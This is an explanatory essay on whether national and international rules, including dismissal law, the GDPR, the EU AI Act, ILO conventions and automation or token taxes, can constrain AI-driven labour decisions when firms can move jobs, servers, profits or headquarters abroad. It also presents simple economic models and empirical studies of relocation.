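# Can international rules constrain AI-driven labour decisions when firms can relocate?

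## AI-driven labour decisions and the ways firms can escape rules on them

An AI-driven labour decision is a decision about workers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes or shapes, or an employer's decision to use AI instead of workers. Governments regulate such decisions mostly through national law on dismissal, personal data, working conditions and tax. But many employers operate in several countries, and if one country makes it harder or more expensive to use AI in these ways, a firm may move part of its business to another with laxer rules. This possibility is the main argument for international rules, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would work, since some countries will probably not join.

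### Managing workers and replacing them

Algorithmic management is the use of automated systems to hire, assign, pay, monitor, discipline or dismiss workers. The ride-hailing company Uber used software to block drivers' accounts without human involvement, temporarily for suspected fraud and permanently for persistently low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn through Uber. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022, as the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The authority applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions that software alone makes about people. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

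A replacement decision is an employer's decision to cut jobs or leave them unfilled because AI will do the work. *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (Kahl, 2026) reports that Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions across Europe and cites AI as a reason. Managers negotiated for six months with works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff, and offered voluntary departures in Spain, France, Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large restructurings, lists the lost jobs as call-centre roles. About 14,000 of the unit's 22,600 employees handle inquiries and claims by phone, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder.

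A law against fully automated dismissal covers Uber's use of software to dismiss drivers, whose jobs remained because other drivers could serve the same passengers. It does not cover the cuts at Allianz Partners, where software is taking over the work but executives made the decision and people planned and negotiated the cuts. To restrain decisions to replace workers, a government needs another measure, such as a duty to consult staff, a limit on redundancies or an automation tax, which charges a firm for each task or job it hands to machines.

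The two cases also differ in how easily the work could move elsewhere. A passenger in Lyon needs a local driver, but a policyholder there can phone a call centre on another continent. This difference comes from the occupation, not the type of decision, because software can also manage call-centre staff and machines can also replace people in jobs that cannot move.

### Five things a firm can move

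Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a more lenient country's rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines it more narrowly as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. Companies often deploy an AI system far from the country where they built it, and harm may occur in a third place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with arbitrage, cross-border harms, governments' unequal capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards.

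The review covers the safety of general-purpose AI, so its account fits the companies that build AI better than the employers who use it. It also does not estimate how often firms relocate. Tshilidzi Marwala makes a similar argument in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), comparing AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Marwala writes that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome "might" move their work, but does not name any who have.

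An employer has more ways out than the word "relocate" suggests. It can move:

- The job. The firm closes a post in the strict country and opens one elsewhere, in a subsidiary or through a contractor.
- The computing. Workers stay at their desks while the software that ranks, schedules or replaces them runs on servers abroad.
- The profits. A subsidiary in a low-tax country owns something valuable, such as the software, and charges the rest of the group for using it. Staff and customers need not notice.
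- The legal entity. The group moves its parent company abroad, or sells the business to a foreign owner.
- Its presence in a market. The firm stops selling in the strict country. This is the one move that costs it customers by definition.

### An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers

A hypothetical insurer has its headquarters, servers, customers and 1,000 claims handlers in a country that strictly regulates AI at work. A neighbouring country has no rules on it. The insurer wants to use software to rank the handlers and dismiss the slowest, and later to settle most claims without a handler. The strict country's parliament can restrict either plan, but it has to choose a connecting factor, which is the fact that brings a case under the rule. The table shows what happens if the insurer makes a single move and leaves everything else in place.

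| What the insurer moves | Rule tied to the workplace | Rule tied to the server | Rule tied to the customer | Rule tied to the parent company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 jobs | Escapes | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered |
| The computing | Still covered | Escapes | Still covered | Still covered |
| The profits | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered |
| The parent company | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered | Escapes |
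| Its market presence | Still covered | Still covered | Escapes | Still covered |

A workplace rule might forbid any employer to dismiss someone working in the country based solely on a software decision. Under EU law, an employer cannot avoid such a rule by choosing a foreign law in the employment contract. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, determines which country's law governs a contract. It lets an employer and employee choose a foreign law, but the employee keeps any protections that cannot be waived by contract under the law of the country where he or she habitually works. A temporary posting abroad does not change that country, so the employer would have to move the work itself to avoid the rule.

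If the insurer wants to replace workers with AI, it can avoid an automation tax in the strict country by first moving the 1,000 jobs to the lenient country and then automating them there. The strict country's law still governs the 1,000 dismissals, so severance pay and consultation duties make the move more expensive.

A rule tied to the server's location is much easier to escape, because the insurer can sign a hosting contract abroad without moving any of its handlers. A government can make this harder by regulating the export of data. Before the 2026 fine, the Dutch authority had fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' personal data to the United States, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. But the insurer can still use a host abroad, with more paperwork, because the GDPR permits such transfers if the EU has judged the destination's protections adequate or the company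 uses an approved mechanism, such as standard contract clauses.

EU legislators instead tied the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, to the place where someone uses a system's output. The European Commission's *Recital 22*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, describes a firm in the EU that hires an operator outside it to do work with a high-risk AI system. The operator processes data sent from the EU and returns only the result. To prevent firms from avoiding the rules this way, the Act also covers the foreign operator when it intends the output for use in the EU. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, a legal commentary, calls this rule novel and far-reaching. The insurer therefore can't escape the Act by hosting the ranking software abroad as long as the handlers it ranks work in the EU. If the handlers leave too, and a foreign subsidiary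 ranks them for its own purposes, nobody uses the output in the EU and this ground for applying the Act disappears.

A rule tied to the customer might require a human to review every rejected claim from a resident of the strict country. An insurer that moved its handlers, servers and headquarters abroad would still owe its customers that review, and could escape the rule only by giving up the market. Rome I works in a similar way for ordinary insurance of risks inside the EU. The law of the member state where the risk is located governs the contract unless the parties validly choose another law from a short list. A customer rule also applies to foreign rivals. A workplace rule doesn't cover them, so under that kind of rule business can shift to them even if no firm moves.

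A rule that protects customers may keep people employed to review claims, but it does not determine where they work or how insurers use software to manage them. Parliament could also admit to the market only insurers that treat their claims handlers decently in every country, but it would then be regulating workplaces abroad, and other governments could object.

If the rule applies to the parent company and, through it, to the whole group, the insurer cannot escape it by moving the 1,000 jobs to a foreign subsidiary. It would have to move the parent, and how hard that is depends on the legal test for where a company is located. Rome I uses the place of central administration, which is harder to change than an entry in a company register. The insurer could also give the work to an independent contractor, if the rule covers only the group's own companies.

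The location of a firm's headquarters can affect which regulator enforces a rule, as well as whether the rule applies. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that more than 170 Uber drivers complained to it through a French association. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main EU establishment in the Netherlands, though the same law, the GDPR, applied in both countries.

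Moving profits abroad does not let a firm escape any of the four rules, because none of them taxes profits. Suppose the insurer replaces all 1,000 handlers, who each cost €50,000 a year, with software that costs €10 million a year to run. It saves €40 million a year. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the software and charges the insurer a €40 million licence fee, the gain appears in that country, unless the tax authorities successfully dispute the price. A government that hoped to pay for the handlers' retraining with profits tax would collect little, although all the job cuts took place on its territory. An automation tax would avoid this problem, but the insurer could escape it by moving the jobs abroad before automating them.

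How vulnerable a rule is to relocation therefore depends on its connecting factor. A stricter rule gives the insurer more reason to leave, but the connecting factor determines whether escaping the rule would require a new hosting contract, 1,000 redundancies, a new headquarters or giving up a national market.

### Forms of coordination

Countries can try to prevent these kinds of escape by adopting a common rule. Those that accept the rule form a coalition, and regulated activity that moves to non-members is called leakage.

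Under common minimum standards, each member enacts at least an agreed level of protection. If the lenient neighbouring country joins, the insurer can no longer avoid the rule by moving the 1,000 jobs there, though it may still be able to avoid it by moving them to a third country. The newest example of such standards is Convention 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a June 2026 treaty on platform work.

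Under mutual recognition, members accept one another's approvals. Marwala proposes it for AI safety, so that a system that meets an accepted technical standard in one country would not need a second certificate in another. The precedents in the United Nations University article are the standard shipping container and the Basel Accords on banking. Recognition makes it cheaper to comply in many countries at once, which matters most to small firms that cannot afford teams of lawyers. But it needs a common minimum standard. Without one, it can make arbitrage easier, because the insurer could have its software approved by the most relaxed member and use it everywhere.

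A tax floor applies to profits. Governments agree on a minimum rate, and a top-up tax raises a multinational's rate in a low-tax country to that minimum, whichever government collects it. The global minimum tax of 15% works this way. It would reduce the insurer's gain from moving its €40 million but would not affect the decision to replace the handlers.

Trade conditions can put pressure on firms in countries that never agreed to the rule. A country that has agreed to it can make access to its market depend on how a foreign firm behaves, or it can impose a border measure, which is a charge, ban or condition that offsets another country's laxer rules. Marwala suggests a mild version, in which developers may sell their models only if they keep auditable records of how they train, test and monitor them.

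Non-binding principles are the easiest to agree on because no government can enforce them against another. They can still provide common definitions for later national laws.

A government with a large market can also regulate alone and hope that other countries copy its rules. Such copying is known as the Brussels effect. Chatham House, a British policy institute, finds that this effect has yet to appear in AI. Many countries that might have followed the EU have taken other approaches, and the institute judges that they are more attracted to investment than to comprehensive regulation.

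International coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues note that it limits national sovereignty, reduces the room for regulatory experiments and can require long negotiations among countries with different priorities. It also makes it harder for a country to fit rules to its own economy and institutions. They leave open where coordination is necessary and what form it should take. Having less room to experiment is a considerable drawback for labour rules, because no country has long experience of regulating the replacement of workers by AI.

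### What the ILO, the OECD and the WTO can do

The ILO is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. It writes labour treaties, called conventions, and its experts examine how the countries that join them apply them. It can therefore set a common minimum for algorithmic management in some detail, but it cannot fine a company or force a country to join a convention. Garcia (2026) notes in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* that Convention 193 requires ratification, by which a state binds itself to the treaty, and then implementation in national law.

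The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, produces research, recommendations and model rules. Its 2019 AI principles are non-binding. It has gone further on tax, hosting negotiations among more than 130 countries on the global minimum tax, but it cannot levy taxes, so each government had to pass its own law. Its guidelines for multinational companies come closest to a rule on parent companies. Governments that adhere to them run offices that hear complaints about a firm's conduct abroad. These offices can mediate and publish their findings, but they cannot order the insurer to reinstate or compensate anyone.

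The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers binding agreements on trade in goods and services. It affects labour rules mainly by limiting the conditions countries can place on trade. If the strict country shut out insurers from its lenient neighbour, the neighbour's government could bring a case. If the neighbour won and the strict country did not comply, the neighbour could get permission to retaliate, for instance with tariffs. Enforcement has weakened since the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum in December 2019, because a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The WTO cannot hear a complaint from a dismissed claims handler or oblige a country to regulate AI at work. It does not write labour standards either, and in 1996 its members' ministers, meeting in Singapore, named the ILO as the competent body for those.

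## What economic models predict about automation, taxes and relocation

The best rule for one country depends partly on what its neighbours do. In a small numerical game, governments that compete for employers can end up with weaker rules than any of them wants, although different numbers can support leaving them to compete.

### Two governments and the employers they share

In an example with invented figures, two countries of equal size each have a strict rule on AI at work. The rule is worth €30 million a year to each country's residents. Employers that could operate in either country bring in a total of €100 million a year in wages and taxes, which is split evenly between the countries as long as their rules match. If only one country weakens its rule, €40 million of this moves there. The table adds up these figures, in millions of euros a year.

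| | B keeps the strict rule | B weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the strict rule | A 80, B 80 | A 40, B 90 |
| A weakens it | A 90, B 40 | A 50, B 50 |

If B stays strict, A gets €80 million a year by staying strict and €90 million by weakening the rule. If B weakens it, A gets €40 million by staying strict and €50 million by weakening. A does better by weakening in either case, and so does B. Both therefore end up with €50 million instead of €80 million, even though both governments value the rule. A treaty that bound both to the rule would be worth €30 million a year to each.

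The result depends on how much business would move. A government weakens its rule when the business at stake is worth more than the protection it gives up, and in this example the business is worth 40 and the protection 30. If only €20 million of business would move, a country that weakened its rule alone would get 70 instead of 80. If the other country weakened its rule, a country that stayed strict would get 60, compared with 50 if it weakened its rule too. Both would therefore keep the rule without a treaty. Predicting what governments will do requires evidence from outside the game on how readily firms move.

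The relative size of the countries also matters. Suppose A has 90% of the employers and workers and B has 10%, so that the rule is worth €54 million to A and €6 million to B. If both countries have strict rules, B gets €16 million. If B weakens its rule, it attracts €40 million of business from A and gets €50 million. A stays strict because that leaves it with €104 million, compared with €90 million if it weakened its rule too. B therefore has no reason to sign a treaty that contains only the common rule. But A would gain €40 million from B's membership, so it could afford to pay B the €34 million that B would give up by joining.

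### The case for letting governments compete

Now suppose the rule protects few workers, delays useful software and costs each country €10 million a year more than it is worth. Each country gets €40 million a year if both keep the rule and €50 million if both drop it. Competition pushes both governments to drop the rule, while a treaty would require them to keep it.

The economist Charles Tiebout set out an early version of this argument in 1956. In his model, households choose among towns with different taxes and services, and a town loses residents if its taxes are too high for the services it provides. Competition gives towns a reason to improve and lets people with different tastes live under different rules.

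The argument is weaker for labour rules, because the people who move in Tiebout's model are the ones who pay the taxes and use the services. When an insurer closes a call centre, the employer makes the decision and the claims handlers bear the consequences. The government learns from the closure that its rule was expensive for the employer, but not how much the staff valued it.

Competition between countries also lets governments experiment. No government knows the right rate for an automation tax, and if several try different rates, the others can copy whatever works. A single worldwide rule would leave nothing to compare, and Bengio and colleagues count this loss among the drawbacks of coordination. But relocation can limit what governments learn. If a country taxes automation alone and its firms leave, other governments learn that the tax fails when one country adopts it alone, but very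 little about how it would work if neighbouring countries had it too. A common minimum standard could partly solve this problem, since members could still test stricter rules, though not looser ones.

### Why firms may automate more than they would jointly choose

Firms can fall into a similar trap even when they are all in the same country. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving in wages. The worker then has less to spend, but the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry, so the firm counts only its own share of them when deciding whether to automate.

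The model needs only a few quantities:

- The wage for a task, w, is 1. AI does the same task at a cost, c, of 0.3, so the saving per task, s, is 0.7.
- Workers spend half their income on the industry's product (λ = 0.5). New jobs or benefits replace 30% of the pay that laid-off workers lose (η = 0.3). The demand lost per automated task, ℓ, is λ(1−η)w, or 0.35.
- The friction, k, is 1. Firms automate the easy tasks first, and each further task is harder to hand over. When a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs an extra kα.
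- There are ten identical firms (N = 10).

Each of the ten firms automates until the friction on the next task equals the saving minus the firm's own tenth of the lost demand. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the demand lost per task, N is the number of firms and k is the rate at which friction rises with automation. With s/k = 0.7 and ℓ/k = 0.35, that share is 66.5%. If the ten firms decided together, they would count all the lost demand and automate (s − ℓ)/k, or 35%, of their tasks.

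Both firms and workers are worse off at 66.5% automation than at 35%. At 35%, automation adds 6.1% of the original wage bill to each firm's profit. At 66.5%, it adds only 1.2%, because falling sales offset most of the savings. Workers as a group, counting new jobs and benefits, keep about 53% of their original income at 66.5% automation, compared with 76% at 35%.

Knowing this doesn't help a firm, since its most profitable rate of automation is the same whatever its rivals do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a voluntary pact would fail too, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Rivals can't easily observe how much a firm has automated, though a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records.

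A tax on each automated task corrects the problem when it equals the part of the lost demand that falls on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.315 per task. This tax lowers the automation rate from 66.5% to 35%. A tax on profits does not change the rate, because a firm that keeps 85% of its profit makes the most money at the same level of automation as a firm that keeps all of it. In this model, a global minimum tax therefore has no direct effect on layoffs.

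### When only half the firms act together

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a group of M firms that maximise their combined profit while the others act independently. The group counts only the lost demand that falls on its own members, so it chooses (s − Mℓ/N)/k, which is 52.5% for a group of five firms out of ten.

Their group consists of firms, not governments. The results below use their formulas but treat the group as the firms in a coalition of countries, an extension they do not make. This works only if all ten firms sell in one shared market, so that a layoff anywhere reduces sales for all of them. Profit is the gain over no automation, as a share of a firm's original wage bill, and governments return any tax revenue to the firms.

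| | Members automate | Non-members automate | Members' profit | Non-members' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | – | 66.5% | – | 1.2% |
| Five firms maximise their joint profit | 52.5% | 66.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Five firms pay the full tax of 0.315 | 35% | 66.5% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| All ten act jointly | 35% | – | 6.1% | – |

A half-sized coalition helps its members, but it helps non-members more, because they benefit from the healthier market without limiting their own automation. The coalition also prefers a weaker tax. A tax of 0.14 is enough to reduce its firms' automation to 52.5%, while the full 0.315 would leave them earning less than they did with no coordination.

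This makes large coalitions unstable. If each of the ten firms has its own country, and each government cares only about its firm's profit, a country does better by leaving any coalition of four or more, even though the remaining members relax their restraint after it leaves. The limit does not depend on the numbers chosen here, as long as firms automate some but not all of their tasks. If governments also care about their own workers' incomes, they become stricter, but the limit stays the same. A larger coalition needs something else to hold it together, such as payments to reluctant members or penalties for those who leave.

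Even governments that accept the same model may disagree about the target and so want very different treaties. The 35% rate is best for profits alone. A government that gave workers' income one third of the weight and profits two thirds would want no automation at all, which would require a tax of 0.665 per task.

If all ten firms are in one country that charges the full tax of 0.315, but can move an automated task to an untaxed country for 0.10, they pay the 0.10 instead of the tax and automate 56.5% of their tasks. This moving cost is also an addition to the original model. The share is below 66.5% because moving is a cost too, but the government collects nothing. The firms' profits fall to a level that is lower than it would be with no automation, by 1.8% of the wage bill.

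A tax just under 0.10 would leave automation at almost the same rate, keep the firms at home and raise revenue worth nearly 6% of the wage bill. If the government returned the money, profits would be about 3.8% above the no-automation level. A government acting alone therefore does better with a low tax that firms will pay than with the tax that is correct in theory. Coordination raises the rate it can charge, because firms then have to move further to avoid the tax.

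Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note briefly, without giving numbers, that a tax in one country could push AI adoption offshore. They think this strengthens the case for coordination or for border measures like those in carbon policy. If a country charged 0.315 on the relocated tasks when their output came back for sale, and trade law allowed it, firms would save nothing by moving.

### How much depends on the assumptions

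The result depends most on the assumption that workers spend half their wages on their own industry's product, which is unrealistic for insurance claims handlers, for example. If workers spend 5% of their income on it, the correcting tax falls from 0.315 to about 0.03, well below the moving cost, so a government could impose it alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so a model of a single industry understates the harm. That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but in a small country much of the lost spending would have gone on imports. Foreign firms bear that part of the loss, which strengthens the case for joint action but gives each government less reason to act alone.

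The tax also shrinks if laid-off workers recover quickly. If new jobs and benefits replace 80% of their lost pay instead of 30%, the tax is 0.09, again less than the cost of moving. At 100% the problem disappears. Above 100%, when displaced workers find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, since studies of earlier layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. They also accept that the effect may be too small to detect if workers find new jobs fast enough. Its distinctive sign would be mass layoffs alongside falling profits, but they write that displacement is not yet large or fast enough for this to show.

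The model covers a single period. Firms cannot easily undo investments in AI, which is a reason to act early. But workers retrain and new occupations appear, so the right tax should fall over time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which the best tax on robots eventually drops to zero, as displaced workers retire and younger ones choose other jobs. If a treaty took a decade to negotiate, it might take effect after much of the need for it had passed.

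The model also leaves out customers' gains from lower prices. In the basic version, AI makes a task cheaper without producing more. An extension lets AI produce more per task, and firms then automate even more because each hopes to take customers from the others. Prices fall, but the model's measure of welfare adds up money and leaves out the extra goods it buys. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say explicitly that they don't claim better AI makes society worse off on balance. The omission is serious for international coordination, because a country that imports the product and employs few people to make it gets the lower prices and almost none of the layoffs, so it has little reason to join an agreement.

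The paper describes each of its simplifications as conservative, meaning that the real problem is probably worse than the model shows. This is hard to reconcile with its own points about retraining and prices, which both reduce the problem. The model gives good reason to think that competing firms can automate too much, but it does not establish by how much, and the case for an international tax depends on the amount.

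### Tokens, computing, robots and sales

To collect an automation tax, a government has to know which tasks machines have taken over. That is easy to tell when an insurer dismisses 1,000 claims handlers and buys claims software, but hard when a new insurer never hires any handlers. Most proposals therefore tax something that is already metered or invoiced.

Existing taxes favour replacing staff with AI. An employer who does so stops paying payroll tax on them, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that extending payroll tax to AI would be the most natural remedy, but it is unclear how to measure the "pay" of an AI "worker".

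A token tax is a tax on the use of language models, which read and write text in short pieces called tokens. Providers usually bill by the token. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on that bill, which the provider would pay to the government of the country where the user is. Companies that rent out computing power would check the token counts against their own records. If that failed, the authorities would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort inspectors would examine the provider's systems. The first two methods remain unsolved technical problems, so for now the tax would depend on inspections.

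A compute tax charges for processing, measured by the number of operations, the hours of server time or the electricity a data centre uses. Meters make this easier to check than a token count. But processing is easy to move, and Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres encourage firms to run their models in another state or country. They write that adopting the tax in several countries or states at once would reduce this relocation, and that a tax on the use of AI is harder to escape.

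A robot tax, in the narrow sense, applies to physical machines or the income they generate. It is due where the machine operates, so the owner has to move production to avoid it. The closest thing to a real example is South Korea's 2017 change to its tax incentives for investment in automation.

A sales-based levy taxes the revenue that an AI company earns from customers in a country, wherever the company has its offices or servers. Some countries already tax certain digital businesses this way. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has raised the idea of a levy of about 3% on revenue from the use of models.

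The table compares these designs with the automation tax.

| Levy | Place that counts | Main way out | Effect on an employer replacing staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Where the job is | Move the job, then automate it | Direct |
| Token tax on providers | Where the provider is | Buy from a foreign provider | Through the price of AI |
| Token tax on users' bills | Where the user is | Run a model in-house | None if business use is exempt |
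| Compute tax | Where the data centre is | Use servers abroad | Through the price of AI |
| Robot tax | Where the machine works | Move production | Direct, for physical work |
| Sales-based levy | Where the customer is | Book the income elsewhere | Through the price of AI |

A charge on AI use would miss companies that run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, because they receive no bill for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. Faivre and Cen would combine the charge with a tax on data centres, although they think a low rate would not persuade many ordinary companies to build their own AI.

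### The territorial objection

The best-known criticism of token taxes is that they help foreign suppliers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes a recent American debate on this point. The investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal charge per token on AI providers. Dave Friedman replied that taxing domestic providers amounts to subsidising foreign ones, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, made the same argument.

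Friedman also argued that tokens are a poor thing to tax. They are an internal accounting unit, and because providers design the software that counts them, providers could reduce the count without changing the service. By Friedman's figures, prices per token have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either far too heavy or trivial.

A percentage surcharge on the user's bill avoids several of these problems. French customers would pay the same rate whether their provider was American or Chinese, and the number of tokens would hardly matter because the tax is based on the price. But this makes it effectively a sales tax and undercuts one of the arguments for it. Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to computing operations because a more efficient model needs fewer operations to produce the same text, while the number of tokens stays the same. A fixed charge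 per token has that advantage, but under their percentage design, revenue falls whenever greater efficiency lowers the price.

Wossnig tests the objection in a simulated economy of 2,000 households, where robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over cognitive work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges businesses in the host country a licence fee well above the cost of running it. In the main version, this surplus is about 13% of the host's output every year. Ordinary corporate tax collects almost none of it, because the businesses deduct the fee as an expense. The insurer's €40 million licence fee creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

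The simulation compares several taxes once automation is nearly complete:

- A 15% tax on income from robots raises 1.5% of output and does not touch the AI owner's surplus.
- A 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the host country raises 3.7%.
- A 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves the country raises about 4%, though tax treaties usually cap such charges at much lower rates.

Wossnig then simulates moving servers abroad, cutting the host country's share from 100% to 20%. The levy on AI revenue still raises about 3.7% of output. This result is true by definition, as Wossnig acknowledges, because a tax on sales to local customers does not depend on where the servers are. It is still a useful answer to Friedman and Luckey. Their objection applies to a country that taxes the AI companies based there, as the United States would. It has much less force against a country such as the United Kingdom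 that imports AI and taxes what its residents buy.

In another version of the model, the AI company can avoid both the levy and the charge on licence fees on part of its licence income by booking it through a low-tax country. With all the taxes in force, making this easier cuts the host country's revenue from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. A government using a sales-based levy would therefore need rules on where companies record income, which are easier to enforce with other governments' help.

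Taxing the surplus can also reduce output, which settles at about 78% of its untaxed level when the owner responds by supplying less AI. Revenue still rises with the tax rate, up to the 40% that Wossnig tried, but the simulation caps the damage in each period, so it cannot rule out that revenue would fall above some rate. It also leaves out retaliation. Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China to resist such taxes, and propose a "coalition of the willing" because a group would be harder to pressure than a single country.

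The 3.7% is not a forecast, because Wossnig assumed the size of the surplus, using profit margins in other industries as a guide. The surplus could be much smaller if competition drives down the price of AI. The ranking of the taxes stayed the same when the surplus was larger or smaller, but it depends on the surplus belonging to the owners of AI models.

In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), once software can do all essential work, the scarce input is the physical equipment it runs on, including computers and robots, and the owners of that equipment receive a growing share of all income. The paper concludes that only policies aimed at such capital will reduce inequality for long. Wossnig instead expects competition to push down the return on chips, because anyone can buy or rent similar ones. If Growiec, Prettner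 and Szkróbka are right, a levy on the revenue of those who own AI models would miss most of the surplus, and governments would have to tax equipment that its owners can locate in another country.

### Raising money and changing the decision to replace workers

A tax can raise a lot of money from AI without saving any jobs. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine taxes only as a source of revenue, not as a way to steer behaviour. They worry that governments depend heavily on taxing wages. In their model, a tax on labour can raise at most (1−a)/(1+ε(1−a)) of output, where a is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income to 18% when it receives 80%.

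Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. Token taxes and levies on digital services fit this plan only if they fall on final consumers. Because taxes on robots and computing power would discourage useful investment, Korinek and Lockwood would delay them until AI systems produce most goods and use much of the output themselves.

This advice conflicts with the aim of slowing layoffs. An insurer that buys software to settle claims is a business customer, so it would pay no tax on the software if the tax were limited to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption, although they present token taxes partly as a form of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. The exemption makes sense for raising revenue efficiently, but it leaves most decisions to replace staff untaxed.

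Even without the exemption, the proposed rates are too low to change many decisions. The insurer in the earlier example would pay €1 million a year under a 10% surcharge on its €10 million of software, against a saving of €40 million. The rate would have to be 400% to wipe out that saving. In the ten-firm model, a 10% tax on the cost of AI, passed on in full, lowers automation from 66.5% to 63.5% of tasks. Lowering it to 35% would take a 105% tax.

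A government that wants revenue can tax sales to its residents, as in Wossnig's simulation, wherever firms put their servers and jobs. Relocation is a bigger problem for a government that wants to slow the replacement of workers, because it has to charge employers enough to affect their choice, and a charge that large gives them a strong reason to move the jobs before automating them. The simulation cannot show how employers would respond, because it assumes that automation spreads on a fixed schedule regardless of the tax.

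Tax revenue can still help displaced workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending it on retraining and wage insurance. If these programmes raise the share of lost income that workers recover from 30% to 50% in the ten-firm example, the automation rate that would be best for all the firms together rises from 35% to 45%. The rate they choose rises only from 66.5% to 67.5%, so there are slightly more layoffs, though they do less harm.

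## Statistical studies of whether firms move when labour rules or taxes tighten

In the two-country game, governments needed a treaty if €40 million of business would leave but not if only €20 million would. Economists have tried for decades to estimate how much business moves in practice. Most of their data come from manufacturers and predate generative AI, but the estimates suggest that profits move much more easily than jobs and that some strict labour rules make firms less likely to leave.

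### Dismissal rules and foreign investment

Strict dismissal rules make it expensive for a multinational to close its operations in a country. This discourages firms from opening there, but it also discourages firms that are already there from leaving.

Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, found that foreign direct investment, the money companies put into businesses they control abroad, rises when a country loosens its employment protection. The effect is larger for investment that firms can move most easily. Olney also found that governments undercut each other's rules to attract this investment. But investment is only a rough guide to jobs, because a company that buys a foreign rival adds to the figures without moving anyone's work.

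The effect of labour rules also depends on where an affiliate's customers are. *Employment Protection and FDI Revisited*, by Norbäck, Skedinger and Duanmu, studies the foreign affiliates of Swedish multinationals. It finds that under stricter employment protection, firms open fewer exporting affiliates and those affiliates employ fewer people, while affiliates that sell only to local customers employ more people and sell more. An earlier version, *Employment Protection and Multinational Enterprises*, which covers 20 countries from 1965 to 1998, suggests that this is because local rivals have to follow the same rules. The rules therefore put an affiliate at little disadvantage in the local market, but at a greater one against foreign competitors when it exports. A call centre that serves customers abroad is like the exporting affiliates, while a ride-hailing company is closer to the local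 ones.

The effect of severance pay on a firm's decision to leave depends on the costs and savings of the move. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example could save €15,000 a year on each of its 1,000 claims handlers by moving the jobs to the neighbouring country, where a new office would cost €10 million. Without severance pay, the move would pay for itself in eight months. If the law entitled each handler to €30,000, the move would cost €40 million and take two years and eight months to pay for itself.

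Dewit, Görg and Temouri (2018), in *Employment Protection and Firm Relocation*, studied relocation among about 15,000 manufacturers in 28 OECD countries between 1997 and 2007. They counted a firm as relocating if it cut its domestic workforce by more than 10% and opened or bought a foreign affiliate at the same time. For an otherwise average firm, they predict a 6.6% probability of relocating under dismissal rules as flexible as Canada's and 2.0% under rules as strict as France's. Large and labour-intensive firms have the most to gain from moving, but strict rules hold them back the most. Dewit, Görg and Montagna (2003), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, had found that strict rules at home tend to discourage investment abroad.

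The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. In the raw data, 11% of the French firms relocated at some point, compared with 2% of the Canadian ones, which is the opposite of the prediction. Dewit, Görg and Temouri control for lasting differences between countries, so their estimate comes from changes within each country over time. But Canada's strictness score hardly changed in those years. The gap between Canada and France is about eight times the standard deviation of Canada's score, so comparing the two countries means extrapolating a long way from small changes. The scores also come from a survey that asks managers how restrictive they find the rules.

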